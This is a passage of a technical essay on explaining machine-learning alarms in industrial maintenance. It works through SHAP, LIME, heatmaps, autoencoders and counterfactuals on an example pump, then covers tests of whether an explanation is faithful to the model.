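With a decision tree, such as the one with limits on vibration and bearing temperature, the explanation is the path that the readings took through the tree, which is also how the tree computed the decision. But the tree has to stay short. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people can handle about seven items at once, so a tree with hundreds of branches is hard to follow in practice. Sensor noise can also make the alarm and its explanation switch on and off when vibration is close to the limit.

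An explainable boosting machine uses a curve for each sensor instead of a few hard limits. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) gives the general form, a sum of separate terms:

$$g(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here β₀ is a constant, each f with one index is a curve for a single input, and each f with two indices is a map for a pair of inputs. Training builds the curves from many shallow decision trees. A classifier then converts the total into a probability. An engineer can plot every curve and see how the score changes over a sensor's whole range, which answers the maintenance engineer's question about forty pumps. For a single alarm, the engineer can also see the exact amount each term added to the score.

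These curves can also expose a questionable model. Mhapsekar, O'Shea and colleagues (2026), in *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance*, monitored a rotary valve in a dairy pilot plant with a vibration sensor. Nobody had measured the valve's wear, so they labelled a record anomalous whenever total vibration was 0.5 mm/s or less, reasoning that a running rotor normally vibrates more than that. The curve for total vibration accordingly changed sign at about 0.5. It shows that the model raises alarms at low vibration, the opposite of what a technician looking for a worn bearing would expect. The curve doesn't show whether that makes sense, and *Value-oriented policy distillation* points out that a domain expert may find no justification for what a perfectly transparent model has learned.

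Having one curve per input helps only if each input means something on its own, as total vibration does. A single sample of a raw waveform does not, so a model with one curve per sample would be useless even though it is transparent.

### Dividing the alarm among the sensors

Suppose the pump's classifier is a neural network, so the engineer needs an attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that applies a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the participants. Here the participants are the sensors, and the proceeds are the rise in alarm probability.

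The engineer runs the classifier on every combination of known and unknown readings. A known reading has this afternoon's value, and an unknown one has the value of a healthy pump in normal running. With V for vibration, T for bearing temperature and I for motor current, the invented outputs are:

| Known readings | None | V | T | I | V, T | V, I | T, I | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
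| Alarm probability | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The Shapley formula gives the contribution φ of sensor i:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all n sensors, S is any group that leaves out sensor i, |S| is the number of sensors in that group, and v(S) is the alarm probability when only the readings in S are known. The square bracket is the rise in probability when reading i joins the group. The fraction is a weight. With three sensors it equals 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two. For vibration this gives:

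$$\phi_V = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.45-0.05) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.80-0.15) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.50-0.05) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.90-0.20) = 0.55$$

An equivalent method that is easier to follow is to reveal the readings one at a time, note how much each adds, repeat this for all six possible orders, and average each reading's contributions.

| Order of revealing | Vibration adds | Temperature adds | Current adds |
|---|---|---|---|
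| V, T, I | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| V, I, T | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| T, V, I | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| T, I, V | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| I, V, T | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| I, T, V | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.55** | **0.25** | **0.05** |

The averages sum to 0.85, which is the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.90, and the screen would name vibration.

However, the averaging hides the combined effect of the two readings. High vibration alone raises the probability by 0.40 and high temperature alone by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.75. The extra 0.25 appears only when both readings are high, and the Shapley rule gives half of it to each sensor. An operator who reads "vibration 0.525, temperature 0.225" can't tell that the combination mattered, although a bearing that shakes and runs hot is more worrying than one with either symptom alone. An explainable boosting machine would show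 the joint effect as a separate term.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions of this additive form, only the Shapley rule satisfies three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, a missing input must contribute zero, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to the output as before, whatever the other inputs are. The proof determines how to divide the rise once the eight probabilities are given, but not what to put in place of an unknown reading.

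That choice of baseline can change which sensor ranks first. Suppose the pump was already vibrating this strongly an hour before the alarm, while the other two sensors were normal, and the supplier uses those readings as the baseline. Vibration now matches the baseline, so it contributes nothing, and the calculation starts from 0.45. Temperature adds 0.35 if it is counted before current and 0.40 if it is counted after, for an average of 0.375. The same table gives the result for a baseline in which the bearing was already hot.

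| Baseline | Starting probability | Vibration | Temperature | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy pump in normal running | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Bearing already hot | 0.15 | 0.675 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Pump already vibrating | 0.45 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.075 |

All three rows are correct. The top row shows how the pump this afternoon differs from a healthy one, and the bottom row shows what has changed in the last hour. An operator might want either explanation but has to know which one is on the screen, so the pump's contract needs to specify the baseline.

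Correlated sensors add a further difficulty. The value 0.45 is the classifier's output for strong vibration at normal temperature. If worn bearings always run hot, the training data may contain no such case, and the output there is close to a guess. Lundberg and Lee avoid impossible combinations by defining an unknown reading through the values it would be expected to take given the known ones, and they offer independence between inputs as a simplifying assumption. Without that assumption, a sensor that the model ignores can receive credit because its readings move with those of a sensor the model uses. Attribution can spread between correlated inputs even in a readable model. In the dairy valve example, total vibration alone defined the label, yet the boosting machine also gave weight to vibration along one axis, which correlated closely with the total. Mhapsekar and colleagues trace that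 axis's prominence to the way they had mounted the sensor.

LIME, another common method, makes small random changes to the input, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. According to Lundberg and Lee, these weights are usually set by rules of thumb, so the inputs' contributions may not add up to the model's output. Bobek, Nowaczyk and colleagues, who worked on maintenance projects for metro trains, steel plants and wind farms, warn in *Why Industry 5.0 Needs XAI 2.0?* (2023) that LIME can give different explanations for nearly identical observations. An operator could then see a different reason on the screen even though the pump is in the same condition. Bobek and colleagues also criticize exact SHAP for the computation it requires, since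 the number of combinations doubles with every added input.

For camera images, the usual attribution is a heatmap that colours the regions with most influence on the output. The widely used Grad-CAM method computes this heatmap from the gradients (the rates at which the output changes) inside an image-processing network. *Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025) reviewed 75 studies and found that such methods are fast enough for near real-time inspection but locate defects coarsely, while methods that alter the image and rerun the model give finer detail but need more computation and are less robust. A heatmap can show that a model rejects bottle caps because of the conveyor belt behind them, but not how the model uses the region it highlights. In an example from Rudin, a dog photograph's heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its heatmap for "transverse flute".

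### Why readings over time are harder

The pump's three inputs are summaries. A model that instead takes one reading per second from each of three sensors over the last ten minutes has 1,800 inputs, few of which mean anything on their own.

*Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that checks crimps, the joints made by pressing a metal terminal onto a wire. A sensor records the force during each press as a curve of 500 points, and the model sorts the curves into good crimps, missing wire strands and crimped insulation. In one example, the nine highest-ranked points had SHAP values of only 0.01 to 0.02 each, while the other 491 together accounted for 0.66. Because the contributions were spread over so many points, the paper averages the SHAP values over four physical phases of the press, which crimping specialists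 already use to read the curve.

Grouping points by phase makes the explanation easier to read, but it requires a choice between showing averages and totals. For missing strands, the average value per point was highest in the phase where the tool rolls the terminal's flanks inward, at 0.00196, compared with 0.00168 in the compression phase. But the rolling phase has only 75 points, while compression has 195. Rolling therefore contributes about 0.15 in total and compression about 0.33, so a screen that showed totals would direct the operator to compression instead of rolling.

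Many machine faults show up throughout a signal rather than at one moment. When a bearing's outer ring has a pit, each passing ball strikes it and adds a faint knock to the waveform at a regular frequency, so no single stretch of the signal stands out. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) demonstrated this on synthetic signals whose class depended on their frequency. The attribution was almost uniform over time, but it peaked at the class-defining frequencies once it was converted to frequencies. *CENDRe* (2026) used frequency to explain a model of real bearing recordings, and the highlighted bands included a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz that an expert could check.

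In *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection* (2022), the highlighted part of the spectrum shifted in proportion to rotational speed, so an engineer who has learned which band indicates a fault at one speed will misread the display at another. The study also built an artificial dataset in which the researchers knew where the relevant information was, and every explanation method only partly met their conditions for a plausible result. One remedy is to explain the decision by a named pattern instead of a frequency band. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) tests whether a network responds to resonances that repeat at the outer ring's fault frequency for the current speed, using simulated signals with randomised frequencies for comparison. A specialist can judge the result directly but has to think of the pattern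 beforehand.

None of this is possible on the pump if the microcontroller passes on only the average strength of the vibration, because the average contains no information about frequency.

Delays and automatic control make decisions based on several sensors even harder to explain. Friction may take twenty minutes to heat a bearing, so an attribution computed in the first minute can't point to the temperature, which hasn't risen yet. *LiteInception* (2026), a study of aircraft faults, points out that maintenance staff need to know both when a signal became abnormal and which sensor it came from, whereas most methods were designed for images or single signals. Control loops can also move the evidence of a fault to a different signal. If cooling water arrives too warm and the controller opens a valve to compensate, the temperature may look nearly normal while the valve position shows the fault.

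*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compares two attribution methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, on a neural network that diagnoses faults in a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 53 measured and controlled variables. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the current input. The methods agreed for most faults. When the reactor's cooling water was at fault, for example, both highlighted the reactor temperature, the temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor and the cooling valve.

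SHAP and integrated gradients differed on four of the faults. One was a random change in the composition of a feed stream, which the network identified with 99% accuracy. SHAP ranked the compressor's work and the separator's cooling-water temperature highest, while integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling-water temperature and valve highest. Neither pair included the feed composition itself. Gravanis and colleagues lean towards SHAP because its two variables had moved further from normal. That suggests they are useful for finding the fault, but a network can base its output on a variable that has moved only a little.

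### Comparing the readings with normal ones

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Engineers train it on data from normal running. The few numbers can't hold every detail, so the network has to learn regularities, such as how bearing temperature follows motor load, and it then rebuilds normal readings well. When readings break those regularities, it rebuilds them as something closer to normal. The gap between the actual and the rebuilt values is the reconstruction error. For sensor i over a time window it can be written as:

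$$e_i = \sum_t (x_{i,t} - \hat{x}_{i,t})^2$$

where x is the actual reading at time t and x̂ the rebuilt one. The total over all sensors serves as an anomaly score, and each sensor's share of the total serves as the explanation. It needs no labelled failures, which suits plants where failures are rare.

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues used this approach at the Boxberg power station in Germany. They showed operators each signal's share and plotted its actual trend beside the rebuilt one, which approximated how the signal should have run.

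The shares are less exact than they look because they depend on how the error is calculated. Suppose that at one moment the pump's vibration, temperature and current readings differ from their rebuilt values by 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 times each sensor's usual variation, respectively. With squared errors, vibration accounts for 78% of the total, temperature for 20% and current for 2%. With unsquared differences, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The order is the same, but an operator could draw different conclusions about temperature.

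These percentages measure how far each sensor departs from normal. If a separate classifier produced the 0.90, the percentages don't explain that figure, because the classifier may not use the sensor that departs furthest. The method also treats anything new as abnormal, so it would flag a healthy pump at its new speed. An error in one sensor can spread to the rebuilt values of others. If slow wear was already present in the "normal" training data, the network may rebuild it accurately and raise no alarm.

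Even an autoencoder's alarm may need an explanation that doesn't rely on the rebuilt curve. In *Interpreting Outliers in Time Series Data through Decoding Autoencoder*, Knab, Marton and colleagues looked for faulty force curves from an automotive production line by clustering the autoencoder's compressed versions of them. The rebuilt curve wasn't used in the decision, so they applied attribution methods to the half of the network that does the compressing. For one faulty curve, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP all highlighted the late stretch where the fault was visible. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network's layers, spread its scores over other parts of the curve. The detector found 63% of the 38 faulty curves in the test set. The rest raised no alarm, so nothing prompted anyone to ask for an explanation.

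### What would have prevented the alarm

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input, usually the smallest, that would have changed the output. The eight probabilities for the pump are enough for a rough version. If the classifier raises an alarm at 0.60 or above, changing one reading to normal and leaving the others as they were shows which changes would have prevented the alarm. The probability would have been 0.20 with normal vibration and 0.50 with normal temperature, so either change would have prevented it. With normal current, the probability would have been 0.80 and the alarm would still have sounded.

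Temperature contributed less than half as much to the alarm as vibration, but a normal reading from either sensor would have prevented it. An attribution and a counterfactual can therefore both be right while emphasising different sensors. A search for the smallest change that would have prevented the alarm might report that it would have stayed off if vibration had been 6 mm/s instead of 9.

*Explainable Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses such what-if searches to look for remedies. In its example, the search traces an anomaly to a drop in temperature at a damaged heat pump. No replacement is available, so the user searches again and finds that lowering the load on the generator might let the damaged pump work adequately in the meantime. This is closer to what an operator wants than a list of scores is.

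The method can also mislead here, because the search only changes numbers in the model's input. The plant may not be able to make the same change, and the machine may not respond as the model does. On the pump, aiming a fan at the temperature sensor would lower the probability to 0.50 and silence the alarm, but the bearing would keep wearing. A search that treats the sensors as independent may also propose a combination of readings that no real pump can reach. An engineer has to specify which quantities can change and which must change together.

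Dix and colleagues label the actual and rebuilt trends at Boxberg a counterfactual, but explain that they only resemble one. A true counterfactual is the nearest input that flips the output, and finding it takes a search. The autoencoder's rebuilt signal is a more normal version of the input. It needs no extra computation, but it may be much further from the actual readings than necessary, or may still count as an anomaly.

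### Similar alarms from the past

A system can also explain an alarm by retrieving similar earlier ones. This helps most when someone recorded what caused the earlier alarm. Dix and colleagues give the example of an anomaly in a coal mill that matches one from two weeks before, which a field operator had traced to clogging. The technician can then start from a possible cause, described in another technician's words.

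The result depends on what counts as similar. Two vibration waveforms from the same fault rarely line up sample by sample, so comparing raw readings works badly. For Boxberg, the team instead grouped anomalies that had similar patterns of reconstruction errors across the sensors. They chose the grouping method after an exploratory analysis and wanted a deeper analysis of it.

A past case can match a new fault's symptoms but have a different cause. If the pump's loose sensor bracket and its worn bearing both show up mainly as vibration, they could leave nearly the same fingerprint, and a technician who trusts the match might replace a good bearing. When a fault has never occurred before, the system will still return the nearest past case unless someone limits how distant a match can be. This limit matters for the pump because its history holds only ten bearing failures.

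### Should the plant explain a black box at all?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should usually build readable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

Her central argument is that an explanation completely faithful to the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Even when an imitation gives the same outputs as the original, it may rely on different variables. For example, a simple model that imitates the pump's classifier could use temperature, which usually rises with vibration, even though the classifier never used it.

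This objection is strongest against LIME and other methods that fit a simple model to a complicated one. It applies only partly to exact Shapley values, because the pump's contributions come from eight runs of the real classifier and add up without error. Baselines and correlated sensors are still a problem, and with hundreds of inputs the supplier has to estimate the values, which brings back approximation error. Rudin's practical point also still applies, because an engineer who investigates a false alarm has to debug both the model and its explanation.

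She also disputes that readable models are less accurate. When the data have meaningful, well-prepared features, she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complicated models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were produced, and fixing those improved the predictions considerably. The most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features. This is her own account of one project, though it is relevant to the mixed and messy records that most plants have.

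Recent industrial comparisons support her only partly. In *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov and colleagues (2026) predicted failures of a truck component with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Their errors earned a total penalty of 37,733 on the benchmark's scale, against 39,123 and 47,612 for neural networks from two other studies. Neural networks evidently weren't necessary there, but a model made of hundreds of trees isn't readable either. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) states that explainable boosting machines reach accuracy comparable to XGBoost. The dairy valve results are consistent with that but are weak evidence, because the label was a threshold on one of the inputs, as Mhapsekar and colleagues acknowledge, and nearly any competent method would have found it. The boosting machine and XGBoost both scored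 100%, and a linear model missed only one record in 258. A test on faults that technicians had confirmed would be much stronger evidence.

The best reply to Rudin comes from raw signals, where nobody has supplied the meaningful features. A readable model given the wrong summaries of a signal makes poor decisions, even if it explains them clearly. *HUST bearing* (2023) trained classifiers on five summary figures from vibration recordings, such as average strength and the sharpness of peaks, and got relatively low accuracy because the figures contain no information about frequency. *Fusion of Quadratic Time-Frequency Analysis and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) argues that when the speed varies, frequencies alone are not enough either, and a network has to learn from how they change over time.

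Engineers can compute better summaries. Hofmann and colleagues object that hand-made features discard information and that complicated ones may have no physical meaning, in which case even a short decision tree built on them is readable only to a mathematician. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in image recognition, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into such networks. Engineers can also split the work into two stages. They first use signal processing or a network to turn the waveform into a few named quantities, such as the strength of the knock at the outer ring's fault frequency, and then use a readable model to reach a decision from those quantities. This restores the named intermediate steps that let Westinghouse's engineers trace a diagnosis, although the first stage still needs separate tests.

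For the pump, which has three summary readings, the readable model should be the default, and the supplier of a neural network should have to show that it catches more failures. Ten recorded bearing failures are too few to detect a difference of one percentage point between the models, so the plant would lose nothing it could measure by choosing the readable one. A black box is easier to justify when the input is a camera image or a raw vibration signal, provided that the explanation passes tests against the model itself.

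### Which method for which question

*Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma et al., 2023) suggests ranked attributions for vibration analysts, who can spot a variable with too much or too little influence, and counterfactuals for operators who expected a different recommendation. The table extends that approach to the other questions about the pump and the bottle-cap line.

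| User and question | Method | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: which reading raised this alarm? | The terms of a readable model, or Shapley values | The baseline, and whether two sensors acted together |
| Operator: why an alarm when I expected none? | Counterfactual | Whether the real pump could reach the changed readings |
| Operator: how should this signal look now? | Actual and rebuilt trends from an autoencoder | Whether the training data cover the present speed |
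| Field technician: what should I check first? | Similar past cases, with each sensor's reconstruction error | Whether someone confirmed the cause of the earlier case |
| Vibration analyst: which pattern did the model respond to? | Attribution over frequencies, or a test for a named fault pattern | The running speed, and whether the waveform still exists |
| Maintenance engineer: how does the model behave across forty pumps? | Short decision tree or explainable boosting machine | Whether the curves make physical sense |
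| Inspection engineer: what part of the image led to the rejection? | Heatmap | Whether the map differs between "good" and "faulty" |
| Model developer: why did the model miss this fault? | A readable model's path or terms, or Shapley values on the stored inputs | Whether the inputs contained any trace of the fault |

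## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A supplier who has chosen an explanation method still has to show that its explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computed. Inspecting a few of them by eye is a poor check. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained several image classifiers to sort semiconductor wafers by their pattern of defects, and explained one of them with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The heatmaps seemed to vary with the type of defect when they were laid over the wafer images. When the researchers removed the wafer images, the heatmaps for all nine classes showed almost the same blob in the upper-left corner. Most of the apparent variation came from the wafer images showing through. The rank correlation between heatmap and defects averaged 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero,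 even though the classifier's accuracy averaged about 90% across the classes.

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it fits what an expert expects, without being faithful to the model. If the pump's classifier had responded to motor current but the screen named vibration, the operator would probably believe the explanation, since failing pumps do vibrate. An absurd explanation may be a faithful account of a bad model, and the developer needs to see it.

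### Deletion of the top-ranked inputs

If an attribution ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top-ranked one should change the output a lot. Resetting the pump's readings to normal one at a time, as in the counterfactual example, lowers the alarm probability from 0.90 to 0.20 for vibration, 0.50 for temperature and 0.80 for current. These drops of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10 are in the same order as the Shapley values.

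To test the whole ranking, the tester resets the inputs one after another without restoring them, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means that the probability fell sooner. For the Shapley order, with straight lines between the points, the area is:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{0.90}{2} + 0.20 + 0.05 + \tfrac{0.05}{2}\right) = 0.24$$

| Order of resetting | Start | One reset | Two reset | All reset | Area |
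|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration, temperature, current | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Average of all six orders | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Current, temperature, vibration | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The 0.24 is hard to interpret without the other two rows. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) uses the same two controls, a random order and the reversed ranking. With three sensors, a random order is the best one one time in six, so the tester needs to check many alarms.

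The buyer can base a pass criterion on the test in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), which measured the gap between ranked and random deletion for each of 30 retail series and checked whether the average gap differed from zero. It did (p < 0.001), but the gaps varied by about as much as their average size, so for some series the ranking was probably no better than chance. A plant should therefore ask for the spread of the gaps as well as the average.

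Results also vary between datasets. *NVExplain* (2026) replaced the top-ranked past readings with average values and reported how often each method passed this test. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for time series, passed 99% of the time on one dataset and 44% on another. Random rankings passed 7% to 17% of the time, and the network's attention weights did slightly worse than random rankings on two of the four datasets.

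The supplier may offer an easier check, which is whether the contributions add up to the rise in probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods designed to make contributions add up pass this check automatically. The pump's contributions sum to 0.85, but a false explanation that gave 0.55 to current and 0.05 to vibration would have the same sum.

The main weakness of deletion is that a reset can create readings the plant never produces. Shapley values have the same problem when sensors are correlated. Resetting only vibration creates an input that describes a pump running smoothly with a hot bearing, so the drop of 0.70 may reflect both the influence of vibration and the classifier's reaction to an odd input. The problem can be worse with raw waveforms, because setting a short stretch to zero leaves an abrupt step at each end, and a network trained to find knocks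 may respond to the steps.

The choice of replacement can even reverse the result. Jia and colleagues compared attention-based heatmaps from a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches, with Grad-CAM heatmaps from a convolutional network, an older type of image classifier. When they first blanked the highlighted parts of each wafer, the transformer's heatmaps scored as much more faithful, with an area of 0.22 against 0.49. When they blurred the same parts instead, the convolutional network's heatmaps scored better, with an area of 0.56 against 0.69. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of replacement for this reason. The pump's contract should also name the replacement values.

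Better replacements help. The tester can reset vibration and temperature together, which brings the probability down to 0.05 and shows that the pair accounts for the alarm, though not how to divide it between them. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, tested explanations for an autoencoder that listens to a wood planer, a machine that smooths boards. They filled the highlighted parts of each recording with the autoencoder's own rebuilt version, which should be close to how the planer normally sounds. Their score is:

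$$F = \max\left(1 - \frac{E_2}{E_1},\ 0\right)$$

E₁ is the reconstruction error of the original recording, and E₂ is the error after the replacement. If the error falls from 10 to 4, the score is 0.6. A map of the reconstruction error itself scored best. This is expected, because the map marks the points with the largest error and the test then replaces their values with ones that remove the error.

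Deletion doesn't work for missed alarms. If a stuck sensor holds the probability at 0.05, resetting readings to normal changes nothing, however the explanation ranks them. The tester would have to put in high readings instead and see which ones raise the alarm.

### Randomising the model's weights

A network's weights hold what it learned from its training data. If an explanation stays the same after someone replaces the weights with random numbers, it can't be describing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a test. The tester computes an explanation, randomises the weights (all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer while the others keep their trained values), computes the explanation again and compares the two.

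The explanation passes if the two versions differ clearly, and the buyer has to decide how much similarity to allow. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists rank correlation among the usual measures of similarity, and names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose heatmaps did not depend on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives the example of an edge detector, whose output looks coherent because it traces the outlines in an image but has nothing to do with the classifier's decision.

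Some similarity is normal even for a good method. An exact attribution depends on how far a reading has moved as well as on the weights, so if vibration has moved furthest, it will rank first in many random networks. The test's outcome therefore depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images.

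Passing a randomisation test is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the explanation depends on the network. Jia and colleagues found that the blob in their wafer heatmaps moved to a lower corner when they switched to another convolutional network. Those heatmaps would probably pass the test, but an inspector could learn almost nothing from them about the individual wafer.

The weight randomisation test requires access to the model's weights, so the supplier will usually have to run it, perhaps with the buyer watching. For a decision tree, which has no weights to randomise, the companion test is to shuffle the labels in the training data, retrain the model and check that its explanations change.

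### Stability under small sensor noise

A vibration sensor rarely gives exactly the same reading twice. The stability test adds noise of the size that the sensor normally produces and checks whether the explanation holds. Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, use the largest ratio between the change in the explanation and the change in the input:

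$$\mu_S = \max_{x_j} \frac{\lVert g(x_i) - g(x_j) \rVert_2}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2}$$

Here xᵢ is the original input, xⱼ is any test input within a small distance of it, and g is the explanation. If noise moves the pump's readings by 0.1 on a common scale, and the contributions change from 0.55, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.28 and 0.06, the explanation has moved by 0.059 and the ratio is about 0.6. A lower ratio is better, but there is no natural threshold for passing. For the operator's screen, a simpler criterion would be enough, such as requiring the explanation to name the same sensor for 99 of 100 noisy copies of the input.

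The tester should also rerun the explanation method on unchanged readings, because LIME and sampled versions of SHAP use random numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how sorting numerical inputs into bins changed LIME's scores. With five or more bins, the change was no larger than the difference between two runs of LIME on the same data, so comparing a single run before binning with a single run after it couldn't have distinguished a real change from noise.

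A stable explanation may still be false. A screen that always named vibration as the reason would be perfectly stable, even when the model had relied on something else. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) treats stability as a useful diagnostic but not as sufficient evidence of faithfulness. In the wafer study, the network with the highest median stability, about 0.99 out of 1, had the worst deletion score. An explanation can also be unstable but faithful. When a reading is close to a limit in the model, the basis for the model's output changes with the noise, and a faithful explanation has to change too.

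### Agreement between methods

An engineer who distrusts one explanation method may run a second and see whether they agree. For the pump, the check passes if both methods rank the same sensor first. If a model has hundreds of inputs, the check might instead require a minimum overlap between the two methods' top ten inputs.

Explanation methods often disagree with one another, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an accompanying online study, participants either resolved the disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve it. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) shows that the problem still occurs, with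 two gradient-based methods giving different explanations for the same sample from FordB, a set of engine recordings.

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. The pump's top-ranked sensor, for example, changed from vibration to temperature when the baseline changed. The tester therefore has to give both methods the same baseline and the same output to explain before comparing them.

If explanation methods still disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, so another test is needed. Knab and colleagues tested the four methods they had tried on force curves from a production line. They altered the parts of each curve that a method had highlighted, then altered parts chosen by shuffling the explanation, and measured how much the autoencoder's compressed version of the curve changed. On 38 faulty and 100 normal curves, Grad-CAM and SHAP gave clearly different results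 from their shuffled versions, while the results for LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation overlapped with theirs. An average of all four explanations also did well, but it gave the weaker methods as much weight as the stronger ones. I expect a plant would gain more by dropping the weaker methods.

Agreement between explanations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods may work in similar ways. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that several versions of SHAP picked the same ten most important features in a set of credit records, and attributes this to their shared way of computing importance. LIME picked only six of those ten. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models trained on wine-quality data. The study attributes LIME's perfect agreement score to the lack of any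 divergence to test.

### Injected faults with a known location

A tester who injects a fault knows the right answer beforehand. The pump's contract already requires 63 such tests, and an explanation that named sensors at random would pass about 21 of them. The tester can change a number just before it enters the classifier, which is quick and easy to repeat. Warming the temperature sensor by hand takes longer but also tests the device, the gateway and the screen.

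Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, ran such a test on a larger scale, in cloud storage rather than a plant. They disconnected disks, disrupted server networks and killed software processes in a working system, recording 171 metrics every minute. Of the 215 resulting series, 83 contained no fault. They compared 18 anomaly detectors, then checked for three of the best whether each metric's share of the anomaly score pointed to the faulty component. The resulting rankings of metrics were almost indistinguishable from random ones. Plant operators therefore can't assume that because a detector catches faults, its sensor scores will locate them.

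However, a wrong answer in this test may come from the model rather than the explanation. When Stanzione and colleagues cut off a server, metrics changed across the whole system, but the labels marked only the components they had disrupted directly. A detector might have responded to the side effects, and a faithful explanation would then count as a miss. Jia and colleagues found a similar mismatch with photographs of manufactured products, where the heatmaps that overlapped best with the real defects had the worst deletion score.

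Combining the two tests helps show whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault. Suppose a technician injects a vibration fault and the screen shows temperature as the explanation. If resetting temperature lowers the probability more than resetting vibration does, the explanation is probably faithful and the classifier is behaving oddly. If resetting vibration lowers it more, the explanation is wrong.

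Injected faults also tend to be simpler than real ones. A sudden jump in one reading is easier to locate than wear that changes all three over months.

### Comparisons on industrial data

Jakubowski and colleagues compared explanations of anomaly detectors in a paper presented at the ICCS conference in 2024. They simulated a mill that rolls steel strip through four pairs of rollers, and generated 20,000 samples with 42 variables each. Anomalies such as reduced bearing or motor efficiency made up 3% of the samples. They explained eight detectors with SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, each in two settings, which gave 48 combinations. To measure faithfulness, they replaced 20 randomly chosen variables with baseline values, repeated this 100 times, and correlated the total attribution of the replaced variables with the change in the anomaly score.

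SHAP scored highest for faithfulness with every detector and was the most stable method for most of them. LIME did reasonably well on tree-based detectors and badly on autoencoders. Counterfactuals usually came last, partly because the researchers had to convert them into attributions, a use they weren't designed for. SHAP was also the most faithful method for a detector that was right in only 4% of its alarms, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that an alarm is worth acting on.

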